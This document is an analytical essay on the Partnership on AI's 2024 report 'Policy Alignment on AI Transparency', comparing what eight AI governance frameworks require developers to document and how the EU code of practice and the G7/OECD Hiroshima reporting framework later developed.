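# Partnership on AI's 2024 Report "Policy Alignment on AI Transparency"

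## What the report set out to compare, and how

In October 2024 the Partnership on AI (PAI), an American nonprofit, published *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 41-page report by John Howell and Stephanie Ifayemi, PAI's head of policy. By then governments and international bodies had begun telling the makers of large AI models what to document about them and whom to share it with. Howell and Ifayemi compared eight sets of these instructions to find out whether they were compatible, where conflicts might appear as policymakers added detail, and how to prevent those conflicts.

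Technology companies, civil society groups and universities founded PAI in 2016. Its page *Transparency and Governance* lists Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft as the original donors. Several of these companies build models that the eight frameworks cover. The bylaws give companies and non-profits equal numbers of board seats, and directors do not decide the findings of individual projects. PAI's *2024 Annual Report* lists 128 partner organisations in 16 countries and puts the corporate share of that year's revenue at 80%. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) puts the corporate share a year later at 53%, with philanthropy supplying the rest.

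### Why regulators rely on documents

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The same model can underlie a tutoring app, a bank's help desk and a tool for summarising medical notes, so any defect in it passes to all three.

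Howell and Ifayemi give several reasons why ordinary regulation suits foundation models poorly. Product-safety law is usually written sector by sector, but a foundation model doesn't belong to any one sector. Nobody fully understands how the most capable models produce their results, and they sometimes show abilities their developers did not expect. The training data are so vast that they are hard even to describe usefully. Other firms adjust the model and build it into products for which they are legally responsible, though they cannot see inside it. Inspectors therefore have to rely heavily on what the developer recorded while building and testing the model.

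Howell and Ifayemi call that record documentation when the developer makes it for outsiders, such as regulators, the public or downstream developers (companies that build products on someone else's model). Suppose a developer discovers before release that its model often garbles drug doses in Portuguese. It records the result and the test method in its technical documentation and includes a warning in its instructions to customers. A Lisbon company building a chatbot for pharmacies reads the warning and adds a step in which a pharmacist confirms every dose. A regulator asks for the full test record and checks whether the developer warned its customers. If a patient is harmed anyway, a court can use the same record to help decide which company was at fault. An auditor reruns the test and compares the score with the developer's figure, then with a rival model's. The format matters for this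 last comparison, because the auditor can't compare the Portuguese scores if the rival published only an average over forty languages.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, one of the two kinds of document that come closest to a common format. A model card is a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model. It describes the model's intended uses, the uses outside its scope and its performance in tests, with separate results for groups of people, such as different ages or skin types. The paper includes example cards for models that detect smiles in photographs and toxic comments.

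The datasheet does a similar job for training and test data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. The paper proposes a set of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators gathered and cleaned it, and what others should use it for.

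Both formats have gaps because they predate today's general-purpose models. As *EvalCards* (2025) notes, the model card template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations, while a datasheet describes a dataset and not the model tested on it. Howell and Ifayemi call the two formats "quasi-standard" and add that there is no standard way to fill them in yet.

In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 empirical studies of documentation in use. They found little evidence directly linking documentation to better governance, and many obstacles that kept practitioners from getting the promised benefits. Howell and Ifayemi, who thank both researchers in their acknowledgments, mostly take the value of documentation as given.

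### What "interoperable" means

Howell and Ifayemi distinguish three uses of the term "interoperability". Policy interoperability concerns rules. Two laws that each require a summary of training data are interoperable in this sense if a single summary satisfies both. Institutional interoperability concerns the bodies that apply the rules, as when a British testing institute and a Japanese one accept each other's results. Technical interoperability concerns products, as when one firm's chatbot can query another firm's database. The report covers policy interoperability, and discusses institutions only where cooperation between them could make up for differences in the rules.

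Policy interoperability comes in degrees. Take two countries that both require a summary of training data:

- **Identical rules.** The wording matches, so the developer writes one summary and files it twice.
- **Different but compatible rules.** One country wants the data sorted by source and the other by language. The developer can comply with both, at the price of two documents, and a researcher who compares models across the border gets two pictures that do not line up.
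- **Direct contradiction.** One country orders the developer to keep a record that the other forbids. Nobody can obey both.

Howell and Ifayemi mainly expect the middle kind of problem. They do not want identical rules everywhere, since countries have legitimate reasons to differ. Some of the people they consulted said that a duty to document personal data in a training set might conflict with privacy rules that require companies to hold as little of it as possible. Others disagreed, and PAI left laws not specific to AI out of the comparison. The report's finding of no significant conflict therefore applies only among AI frameworks, while developers also have to comply with other laws.

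The case for alignment is about both safety and money. Consistent rules make it harder for a company to seek out the most lenient country, and consistent documents let regulators and researchers compare models from different places. Companies also spend less on compliance, which matters most to small ones. Developers in countries without a leading model maker get more foreign models to choose from and a better basis for choosing. PAI judges interoperability less by convenience than by whether countries converge on good practice and hold companies to it.

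This ranking explains the report's warning against a "lowest common denominator". The easiest way to align two rules is to weaken the stricter one. If one framework requires a public summary of training data and another only a private record, dropping the requirement to publish would align them. Howell and Ifayemi therefore want a good baseline first and alignment second. This advice is harder to follow because they also urge governments to start early, before incompatible rules become difficult to change, and report that no consensus exists on what good documentation looks like. They propose joint research to build that consensus, but the research would use up time that starting early was meant to save.

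### How PAI made the comparison

PAI's Policy Steering Committee, a group of outside experts and AI leaders, guided the work plan. Howell and Ifayemi chose these eight frameworks:

| Framework | What it was in October 2024 |
|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Voluntary principles for all AI systems, from a club of mostly rich countries |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary promises by 16 model developers, launched at the 2024 Seoul summit |
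| Hiroshima Code of Conduct | The G7's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced systems |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | A treaty that binds the states that join it, and not developers directly |
| EU AI Act | A binding law with a section on general-purpose models |
| US Executive Order 14110 | A presidential order, partly binding on developers of powerful models |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, with its Generative AI Profile | Voluntary guidance from the US standards agency |
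| UK AI White Paper and follow-up | Non-binding policy for the regulators of individual sectors |

PAI wanted a sample from leading AI-developing jurisdictions that included both national and multilateral texts, both binding rules and statements of principle, and some attempts to foster a shared approach. It kept the number of frameworks small so that it could compare more closely where they overlap and where they might diverge.

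PAI then did desk research and consulted experts from companies, civil society, universities and non-profits, whom it found through its partners and wider contacts. In August 2024 it tested its first conclusions at an online workshop. It sorted each documentation requirement by the stage of a model's life to which it applies: research and development, release, the period after release, or the whole life cycle. Requirements with no stated stage went into a separate category. PAI also marked whether a framework names a specific document, such as an incident report, or only calls for information in general terms. Another table compares the frameworks' legal force, coverage, oversight and plans for more detail.

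Alongside the frameworks, the report includes a column for *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which it calls a comparator. This guidance from Partnership on AI contains 22 voluntary guidelines for model developers, and more of them apply as a model becomes more capable and more widely available. Several guidelines deal with documentation. A company should disclose its plans for testing and risk management before development begins. At release, it should publish a "key ingredient list" covering such things as computing power, architecture and the approach to training data, and give downstream developers what they need to build safely. In its launch announcement for the guidance, Partnership on AI (2023) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose people it had consulted.

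In the blog post *Transparency Through Documentation*, PAI announced two reports, this one on policy frameworks and a separate one on industry practice. Practice can differ widely from policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of developers' openness, found companies most opaque about training data, training computation, and the use and impact of their models after release.

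### Limits of the method

Most of the eight frameworks come from a small group of countries in the Global North, as PAI concedes. The report omits China, a leading AI-developing jurisdiction whose binding rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Leaving out a major binding regime from outside the group removes one of the likelier places to find a real conflict.

The eight frameworks are also not independent. The UK's principles derive from the OECD's, and the US, the UK and the EU all take part in the G7 process that produced the Hiroshima code. Because of these links, and because the report deliberately included frameworks written to encourage a common approach, some agreement was built into the comparison. This makes the finding of compatibility less surprising, though it does not make it wrong.

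The report also gives no scoring rule. PAI does not explain how it assigned each requirement to a stage, whether two people sorted the texts separately, or how serious a mismatch had to be to count as "significant". Some requirements could easily have been placed differently. For example, the report lists environmental impacts at the release stage for the NIST framework, but both at that stage and across the whole life cycle for PAI's guidance. Winecoff and Bogen's sample was not exhaustive either, but they explain how they found and excluded publications, describe the stages of their coding, and list how they classified each item. Readers can check the eight frameworks in PAI's report, which are all public, but they cannot repeat the sorting.

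Using PAI's own guidance as the standard for comparison is a more awkward choice. The stages in the table closely follow the guidance's headings, and in the detailed comparison only PAI's column has no empty cells. A framework with a different structure will appear to have gaps even where it is demanding. PAI's column helps readers see what fuller documentation might include, but it cannot show that PAI's list is the right one. Companies subject to the frameworks also helped write that list.

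The acknowledgments name 41 people who contributed to the report. Fifteen work for technology companies, including four at Microsoft and three at Google DeepMind. Eight come from civil society groups or a trade union, five from universities and research institutes, and four from think tanks. Three come from law and professional-services firms, and another three from the OECD and European standards bodies. The remaining three come from a broadcaster, a foundation and PAI. The list, which may not be complete, includes nobody from a national government and only three people from organisations based in Africa or Latin America.

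PAI consulted widely because it thinks policy forums hear plenty from industry and too little from civil society and the Global South. By that standard, the list represents civil society tolerably but the Global South poorly. Microsoft is prominent, with four contributors, including Natasha Crampton, who joined PAI's board in 2024. The company also later co-published PAI's follow-up toolkit, *Decoding AI Governance*. This doesn't show that companies steered the findings, but it does affect how much weight to give the "widespread agreement" on interoperability that the consultations revealed, because a company that sells one model in thirty countries saves money when those countries require the same paperwork. The same view is better evidence when it comes from civil society groups, which don't stand to save anything.

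## What the eight frameworks ask developers to document

Howell and Ifayemi found more agreement among the eight frameworks on what developers should record than on how to record it. The frameworks also vary widely in detail. The EU AI Act includes itemised lists, while PAI's entry for the UK white paper is one line about recording key decisions. The table lists the frameworks from most to least detailed.

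| Framework | Main records | Audience | Legal force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, information for customers, training-data summary, serious-incident reports | Authorities, downstream developers, the public | Binding on developers |
| NIST framework and Generative AI Profile | Risks, tests, known limits, data curation, incidents | Mostly unspecified | Voluntary |
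| Hiroshima Code of Conduct | Transparency reports, instructions for use, technical documentation, incident records | The public and users; others "as appropriate" | Voluntary |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Notice of powerful models, security measures, results of adversarial tests | US Department of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Seoul Commitments | Capabilities, limits, risk assessments, risk thresholds | The public | Voluntary |
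| Council of Europe convention | Risks, mitigations, records that people need to seek a remedy | Left to national law | Can bind states that join, not developers |
| OECD AI Principles | Sources and logic behind outputs, traceable datasets and decisions | Users and people affected | Voluntary |
| UK white paper | Key decisions over a system's life | Left to sector regulators | Non-binding |

### The more detailed frameworks

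The EU Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare separate documents for authorities, customers and the public. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer must keep technical documentation up to date and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The developer must give companies that plan to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training, using the AI Office's template.

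The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what the file for authorities must contain, including the model's architecture, its number of parameters (the values adjusted in training), the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, and the computation and energy used. *Annex XII* has a shorter list for customers. It omits computation and energy but adds practical details, such as how the model interacts with other software and how much text it can take in at once. The Lisbon company with the pharmacy chatbot would receive this shorter file. A developer that knew about the Portuguese dosage errors could hardly leave them out of its account of the model's limitations.

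Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters and architecture public do not have to prepare either file, but they must still provide the public summary. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Developers of those models must also describe their evaluation strategies, results and adversarial testing, and the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. All these duties have applied since August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 package of amendments, did not change their schedule, as the National Law Review reported. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

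The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its framework as a guide to managing risk inside an organisation, so much of the documentation it recommends concerns process. Howell and Ifayemi list internal policies, the test sets and metrics used, evaluations of security, privacy and bias, environmental impacts, and the risks that remain after a company has taken precautions. NIST's Generative AI Profile applies this guidance to foundation models. NIST doesn't recommend particular tests. It also doesn't specify which document should contain the results or who should receive that document, so a company could follow the framework fully and publish very little.

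PAI expected federal purchasing rules to give the voluntary NIST framework some practical force. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Such a revision would mainly change which risks companies are encouraged to consider, with less effect on how they document them.

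The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions, and most of its documentation provisions fall under the first four. Under the code, developers should test for risks and support this testing with regularly updated technical documentation. They should also keep appropriate records of reported incidents, publish a transparency report for every significant new release, and work towards sharing information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.

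The code gives examples of what would count as "meaningful information" in a transparency report: details of safety and human-rights evaluations, the model's capacities and significant limitations, its effects on society, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses. Howell and Ifayemi are therefore too harsh when they write that the code gives no guidance on this. But it doesn't set a format or a minimum, and its preamble lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. The code remains voluntary, and the OECD has run a reporting framework for it since February 2025.

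Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the Department of Commerce on these models, their protection against intruders, and their red-teaming results. Whether a model fell into this category depended partly on how much computation was used to train it. The order imposed no broader documentation duties. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, three months after PAI published its report, but NIST's Generative AI Profile, which the order had commissioned, remained in place as guidance. Of the eight frameworks, only the EU Act now binds developers directly.

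### The statements of principle

The companies that signed the Seoul Commitments promised to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. They also promised to explain how they assess risks, what level of risk they would treat as unacceptable, and what they would do if a model reached it. The commitments are voluntary and don't prescribe the form of any document, and PAI found no body responsible for overseeing them.

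The Council of Europe convention places its duties on states. A country that joins must have laws or other measures under which developers document risks and the steps they take against them. People whose human rights an AI system has violated must also be able to get the records they need to seek a remedy. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe says the convention is the first international treaty of its kind and opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members. Two countries could both comply while requiring quite different documentation, but each must report regularly on what it has done, which should at least make the differences visible.

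The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls for "meaningful information" suited to the context, including enough for people to challenge an output that harms them. The OECD last revised it in May 2024, partly to clarify what information developers and operators should provide. The UK white paper left sector regulators to apply its five principles. In 2024 the incoming Labour government announced plans for a law on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by mid-2025.

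### Where they agree and where they differ

The subjects that recur across the frameworks are a model's architecture, training data, capabilities, test results and appropriate uses. The documents Howell and Ifayemi found most often are technical documentation, instructions for use, dataset information and incident reports. They took this overlap as a sign that common versions of these documents were feasible if governments could agree on the contents.

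Even when frameworks cover the same subjects, developers may put the information in different documents. Under the Hiroshima code, one company might put its bias tests in a transparency report, while another might leave most of the detail in technical documentation. A reader looking for the same test from both companies would have to search both kinds of document, and only one might be public.

The frameworks also differ on what they ask developers to make public. The EU Act requires developers to give detailed test results to authorities, while the Hiroshima code and the Seoul Commitments call for developers to publish theirs. But the Act is the only one of the eight that requires a dedicated public summary of training data. A developer could therefore comply fully with the Act, which is binding, and still fall short of the Hiroshima code and the Seoul Commitments, which are voluntary, by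 not publishing test results.

The EU and the G7 differ less on incident reporting than PAI suggests. Howell and Ifayemi contrast the EU's duty to report serious incidents with the G7's Hiroshima code, which they say recommends keeping records but does not address reporting by developers. The code's fourth action does address it, though it only asks developers to work towards reporting, and PAI's own comparison table includes the passage. The EU's rules for general-purpose models require incident reports, but only for models with systemic risk, so the duty falls on few developers. The Commission has also published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, which gives them a common format that the G7 code lacks.

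### Training data under four frameworks

Suppose a researcher wants to know why one model makes mistakes with drug doses in Portuguese when a competitor's model doesn't. They suspect that the competitor's model was trained on more Portuguese medical text. Both developers follow the EU AI Act, the Hiroshima code, the NIST framework and the OECD principles.

**EU Act.** The file for authorities must describe the type and origin of the data, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned them, and the number of data points. Annex XI of the EU AI Act doesn't define a data point, so one developer could count web pages and the other could count tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The Commission may prescribe measurement methods to make the files comparable, but this power is meant for the figures on computation and energy. The researcher can't see the file, because authorities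 must treat it as confidential, but can see the public summary, which must be "sufficiently detailed". In October 2024 the AI Office had not yet issued the template for this summary.

Under the **Hiroshima code**, developers should try to make datasets traceable, which they can do by keeping an internal log of where each batch of data came from. The code's examples of what belongs in a public transparency report don't include training data.

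PAI's comparison lists data curation policies among the items to document under the **NIST framework**. Each developer can write down its rules for filtering and cleaning data and keep the document in-house.

Under the **OECD principles**, people affected by a system should get plain information about the sources of data behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". A developer could arguably meet this with one sentence on its website stating that the model learned from public web pages and licensed books. PAI also quotes a principle on the traceability of datasets, which the same internal log would satisfy.

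Under the October 2024 texts, the first developer could break down its public summary by source, with shares for websites, books and code, while the second could break its summary down by language. Each would have a confidential file, a log, a curation policy and a sentence for the public, and could reasonably claim to have met all four frameworks. The researcher would know how much of the first model's data came from books and how much of the second's was in Portuguese, but could not compare the Portuguese medical text in the two models' data.

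The AI Office issued its template for public summaries in July 2025, so summaries in the EU now use the same headings. This solves part of the problem, but the fuller documentation stays confidential, and a developer that keeps its model off the EU market does not have to publish a summary.

### How much the finding of "no significant conflict" proves

Howell and Ifayemi concluded that the documentation requirements posed "no current significant interoperability challenges." They attributed this mainly to how little detail many of the frameworks contained, especially the international ones. They warned that conflicts could appear within months as governments filled in the gaps.

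PAI was right to be cautious, because vague rules can hardly contradict each other. Two frameworks conflict outright only when no set of documents satisfies both. Almost any document could count as "appropriate documentation", so a rule that requires it is compatible with nearly every other rule. Each added detail, such as a required table, unit or deadline, rules out some documents that used to qualify. The overlap PAI found in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about whether the frameworks would still overlap once officials added such details.

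Documentation duties also tend to accumulate, and a developer can usually meet two of them by producing two documents. The eight frameworks contain few prohibitions on recording or sharing information, beyond protections for trade secrets and confidential material, so a search for direct contradictions was unlikely to find many. A better test would be to complete the paperwork for one model under two frameworks and count how much of the first set could be reused in the second. PAI could not have run that test properly in October 2024 because several of the detailed forms did not exist yet.

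PAI says the most extreme inconsistency would be between binding frameworks with divergent requirements. Only two of the eight frameworks, the EU Act and the Executive Order, bound developers. The order mainly concerned reports to one American department, which a developer could file alongside its European documents. The order has since been revoked, rather than aligned with the Act, so no two of the eight can now impose contradictory legal duties on a developer.

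A second study, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), reached a more confident conclusion. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, they reported a "high degree of interoperability" between the Hiroshima code and the rules of G7 members. They looked for provisions matching the code's eleven actions in one document each from Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States. The journal accepted their article in October 2024, the month PAI's report came out.

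Of these documents, only the EU's AI Act is binding. Japan's guidelines incorporate the Hiroshima principles directly, so those two were certain to match. The American document is a set of voluntary company commitments from July 2023, including a promise to report publicly on "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", a phrase that reappears in both the Hiroshima code and the Seoul Commitments. Some of the agreement evidently comes from drafters reusing each other's language. Several of the EU matches are loose because they pair a code for advanced models with the Act's articles on high-risk systems, a separate category with its own duties.

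The frameworks agree least on training data in the comparison by Habuka and Socol de la Osa. Their table has no American entry for data quality, personal data and intellectual property. It lists the EU's public summary of training content and Canada's description of the types of training data in a row for additional elements that the Hiroshima code lacks. They also concede that the code is too unspecific to be of much practical use, and they propose standard formats for transparency reports and incident sharing. Their study supports PAI's finding that governments care about similar things, but it adds little evidence that one document would satisfy every government, because it also compares mostly general provisions.

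### Privacy and copyright

A direct contradiction is more plausible between AI rules and the older laws PAI left out of its comparison, because those laws do contain prohibitions. The people PAI consulted disagreed about whether copyright law, like privacy law, would contradict AI rules.

Whether documenting data conflicts with privacy law probably depends on how detailed the record has to be. The EU's lists include the type and origin of data, which a developer can describe without naming anyone. But a log that traces every item in a dataset could contain links to personal pages or copies of private details, and European privacy law limits how much personal data a company may hold and for how long. A company that wanted complete traceability might have to keep information it would otherwise delete.

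The EU Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including for respecting the wishes of owners who have reserved their rights. Good records would help show whether a developer had complied, but they could also help an author prove in court that a company had used a book without permission. Developers therefore have a motive to keep public summaries general, although this is a conflict of interest more than a conflict of laws. A legal conflict could arise over keeping the data itself, because EU copyright law allows companies to keep copies made for text and data mining only as long as that purpose requires, while an auditor checking a model's documentation years later might need the original dataset.

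## Aligning the EU and Hiroshima codes

In October 2024, officials were about to add detail to two of the eight frameworks. The EU had just begun drafting a code of practice that developers could use to show they met the AI Act's duties, and the G7 had said it would update the Hiroshima code as necessary. Howell and Ifayemi wanted the EU and the G7 to work together before either settled on details the other would find hard to match.

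In Recommendation 2A, "Policy Alignment on AI Transparency" called on the G7 to develop the Hiroshima code during Canada's 2025 presidency into a more detailed framework covering thresholds, relevant risks, and the form and content of documents. The G7 should keep close to the EU's drafting timetable and consult developers, civil society and academics equally. In Recommendation 2B, the report called on those drafting and approving the EU code to make interoperability with other leading frameworks a key objective "to the extent practicable". For example, both codes would call for technical documentation, so the EU drafters should consider what the G7 meant by the term before deciding what the EU's documentation had to contain.

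PAI started with the EU and Hiroshima codes because other governments were likely to follow whoever moved first. Most of the leading developers were based in EU or G7 countries, so officials there could more easily consult them. The two processes also reached many countries, since more than 50 had joined the Hiroshima Friends Group, which supports the G7's work on AI. Howell and Ifayemi saw a risk in this influence if the EU and the G7 failed to consult other countries.

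PAI also made a bolder suggestion, that the G7 might make the Hiroshima code detailed enough to serve as a code of practice under the AI Act, so that developers could follow one text for both. PAI accepted that this might not be practical soon. A code of practice has to cover each of the Act's documentation requirements, including the energy used in training, and the Hiroshima code had no such itemized lists.

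### The EU's Model Documentation Form

Independent experts wrote the EU code, which came out on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and developers who sign it can expect less paperwork than those who prove compliance by other means. But the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

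The transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which combines the Act's lists of information for authorities and for customers. The form recommends lengths for the written answers, such as 20 words on the architecture and 400 on the training process. Developers may use another layout if they record the same information.

Crosses beside each field show whether the answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. The AI Office often gets an exact figure, while the others get a rough one or nothing. The table shows part of the Form for an invented model with 400 billion parameters, trained for 100 days on 12 trillion tokens.

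| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.0 × 10¹¹ | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion |
| Training computation | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs | 10²⁵ FLOPs | Nothing |
| Training time | 100 days, plus total chip-days | 3–6 months | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | 1.2 × 10¹³ tokens | 1 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
| Types of data source | Ticked list | Ticked list | Ticked list |
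| Languages and subjects in the data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Cleaning and processing of data | Description | Description | Description |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

The range for parameters is wide enough to also include a model with 120 billion. The Act doesn't specify what counts as a data point, but the Form also requires developers to state the unit they use, such as tokens, documents or hours of video. Developers can still choose different units, but a regulator will at least know when their figures aren't comparable.

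Not every recipient marked with a cross gets the information automatically. Under the code's rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page reproduces, developers give downstream companies their part of the Form without being asked. The AI Office must request its part, state a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities must go through the AI Office. The public has no right to any of the Form. Developers must publish contact details for requests and the summary of training content that the Act requires, but the code only encourages them to consider publishing more.

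The Form has no field for test results or known weaknesses. The Lisbon company building the pharmacy chatbot would learn what the model is for and perhaps what kinds of product it doesn't suit, but not necessarily that it garbles drug doses in Portuguese. The company can ask for more information if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days, subject to trade secrets. But the company may never ask unless it already suspects a problem.

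### Signatures and enforcement

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office now expected developers to have their documentation ready.

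The Form has no field for much of what the Commission asked developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they guard against model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many developers had published only thin summaries of their training data, or none, and the Commission contacted those with none. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine, and fines for breaching the Act can reach 3% of annual turnover.

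*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It also covers an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

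### The G7's questionnaire

The G7 process produced a questionnaire about the Hiroshima code, but not because of PAI's report. The *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains that, during Italy's 2024 presidency, the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor use of the code. The OECD was already running a pilot when PAI wrote its report.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven parts:

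- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- transparency about advanced systems
- governance and incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- research on safety
- benefits to society

The questions are mostly about what "your organization" does, so a company with six models can file a single report on its general practices. The OECD publishes each report in full. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the company is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They don't check whether the answers are true, but the OECD can remove a company from its list if it discovers false answers.

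*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, examined the first round of reports. It draws on all 24 submissions received by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with people who had designed, used or observed the framework. The survey respondents came from LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so their answers don't represent the industry as a whole.

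Three of the ten authors (Miranda Bogen, Cameron Kerry and Joshua Meltzer) had contributed to PAI's report. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and Meltzer has since joined Amazon Web Services. The study is therefore not a wholly independent check on PAI's ideas, but these ties don't discredit it, and its criticisms apply to large companies as much as to anyone.

The submissions ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. A reader might therefore be comparing one company's general testing policy with another's tests of a single product.

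Bogen and colleagues still make a good case for flexibility. The submitters included cloud providers, telecoms operators, consultancies and three firms with fewer than ten employees. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. A rigid form written for developers of large models would have excluded many of these organisations or led them to give misleading answers. Companies also said that writing the report helped them find gaps and clarify responsibilities, and these benefits don't depend on reports sharing a format.

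Outsiders learned little from the companies' answers that they could compare or verify. Many questions encouraged companies to say they had a policy without explaining it. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some large model developers, which had the most capacity to answer in detail, gave less detail and linked to their own publications instead. Bogen and colleagues recommend a mix of structured and open questions, more figures, and separate guidance for developers and deployers.

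The OECD had reached similar conclusions in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), its analysis of the first 20 reports. Karine Perset had also contributed to PAI's report. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the findings, reports that participants asked for structured answers and separate tracks for different kinds of organisation. They strongly opposed any ranking of reports because they thought it could penalise honesty. This worry is reasonable while nobody verifies the answers, since a company that admits a weakness would score below one that hides it.

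The OECD acted on several of these requests in its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which it launched in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. The new version adds tick-boxes, marks which questions suit developers, application makers or deployers, and covers AI agents. In its launch notice, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to file a report. They included Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which had also signed the EU code.

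### One model under both systems

Those five companies now have to prepare both sets of documents. The table compares the Form with the original questionnaire. Version 2.0 has since made the questionnaire more structured.

| Subject | EU Model Documentation Form | Hiroshima questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, size, languages, selection, cleaning and checks for bias, for one model | Whether the company provides information on data sources, and how it promotes data quality |
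| Evaluations | No field | How the company tests its systems, and which results it publishes |
| Incidents | No field | Whether the company uses incident reports, records its response and shares information |

Developers could reuse the most material in their answers about training data. If the maker of the 400-billion-parameter model has completed the Form, its paragraphs on cleaning data and detecting bias would answer much of the OECD's question about data quality. But the EU's authorities must keep those paragraphs confidential, while the OECD would publish them, so the company's lawyers would probably want a vaguer version for the OECD. The original questionnaire has no questions about the exact token count, computation or energy use. The researcher trying to find out how much Portuguese medical text went into two models would learn little from the companies' answers to it.

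The EU's evaluation requirements are in the code's safety and security chapter, not the Form, and apply only to models with systemic risk. The questionnaire covers testing by any participating organisation. Version 2.0 has boxes for methods such as internal red teaming, third-party testing and public benchmarks. If two companies tick the box for benchmarks, a reader learns that both use them, but not which ones or how their models scored.

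The EU requires developers to report on particular incidents, while in the Hiroshima questionnaire they describe how they handle and share incident reports in general. A developer could answer every question properly without mentioning a serious incident it had just reported to the AI Office.

A developer can comply with both systems, as neither the Form nor the questionnaire forbids what the other requires. They are compatible largely because the EU's Form covers a single model, while the OECD's questionnaire covers a whole organisation. PAI's finding of no serious conflict still holds at this level of detail, but its larger hope was for documents that people could compare across borders, which these two don't provide.

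### What became of the recommendations

The G7 does not appear to have carried out Recommendation 2A. The questionnaire has more detail, but the code seems unchanged. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page still describes a framework built around the code's original eleven actions and mentions no revised text. Version 2.0 includes a question on thresholds, one of the subjects PAI wanted the G7 to settle, but each company describes its own thresholds.

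Canada's role is harder to establish. In its accounts, the OECD credits Japan's presidency with starting the process and Italy's with advancing it, and places the launch of Version 2.0 under France's. It doesn't mention Canada's. Canadian officials may well have discussed the code in 2025, but if they had produced the detailed framework PAI wanted, the OECD would have had good reason to mention it.

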